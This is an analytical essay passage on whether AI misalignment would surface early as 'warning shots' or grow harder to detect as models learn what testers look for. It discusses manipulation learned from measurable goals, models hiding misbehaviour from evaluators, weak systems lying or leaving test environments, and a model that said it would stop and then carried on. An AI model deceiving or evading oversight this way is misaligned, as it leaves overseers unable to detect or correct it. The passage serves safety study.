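Whether testers have an independent standard depends on the failure. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, people can see that it has gone wrong without a detailed specification. For the most violent outcomes, then, the difficulty is seeing the behaviour in time. Slow harm is harder to judge. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano's example of helping somebody decide how to vote. It is easy to measure whether an adviser has persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether the adviser has helped him work out if he should. A system that improves by trial and error on the measurable goal could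 become steadily better at manipulation, and people would have no older system or outside test suite to distinguish manipulation from help.

### Silence or early warning

This may mean that the harder alignment is, the more likely failures are to go unnoticed. The same lack of understanding makes it difficult both to set a system's objectives and to check them, and training against visible faults leaves the hidden ones in place. Capability makes this worse. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which behaviour people will detect and correct, so open misbehaviour could become rarer even if alignment methods had not improved. Developers might then conclude that the earlier problems came from a lack of intelligence and had gone away. Open misbehaviour could also be brief, because an agent that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting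 caught.

The opposite reading is that if alignment is hard, misalignment would show early. Poor alignment methods would leave weak systems misaligned too, and weak systems are bad at hiding it. They would lie clumsily, try to leave their test environments and take resources without permission. Such incidents would be rare if alignment were easy. Carlsmith calls them *warning shots* and quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and would presumably stop building systems that repeatedly fail.

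Carlsmith thinks warning shots are reason for alarm but doubts that they would be enough. Seeing a problem doesn't solve it, and a system that developers penalise for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings. He compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree on the danger by the 1980s, but emissions continued.

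Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will arise and escape detection, but sees no good argument that it would be severe enough for an agent to accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goals. An agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. The standard examples of badly chosen goals come from simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

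If Thorstad is right, faults with a high m would mostly be minor, and the rate of escaped faults would exaggerate the danger. His point about simple systems is a fair criticism of the examples. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned model that understood the question would give the same answer. In Anthropic's investigation of its own incident, a model often indicated it would stop if its target were real, and then carried on.

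Each reading could be right at a different level of capability. The worst-aligned systems would be the easiest to catch among weak systems, but the hardest to catch among systems that can predict what testers look for. Tests of current models have found a good deal of open misbehaviour, which fits the early-warning reading so far, but they don't show how much more capable a system would have to be before the relation reversed.

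How hard misalignment is to recognise also depends a lot on what developers do with the warnings they get. As METR pointed out, ordinary pre-release tests cannot show whether misbehaviour has become rarer or only better hidden. Developers can better distinguish the two with a test they never use for training or for choosing between models, as long as it would still catch the fault after it changes form.
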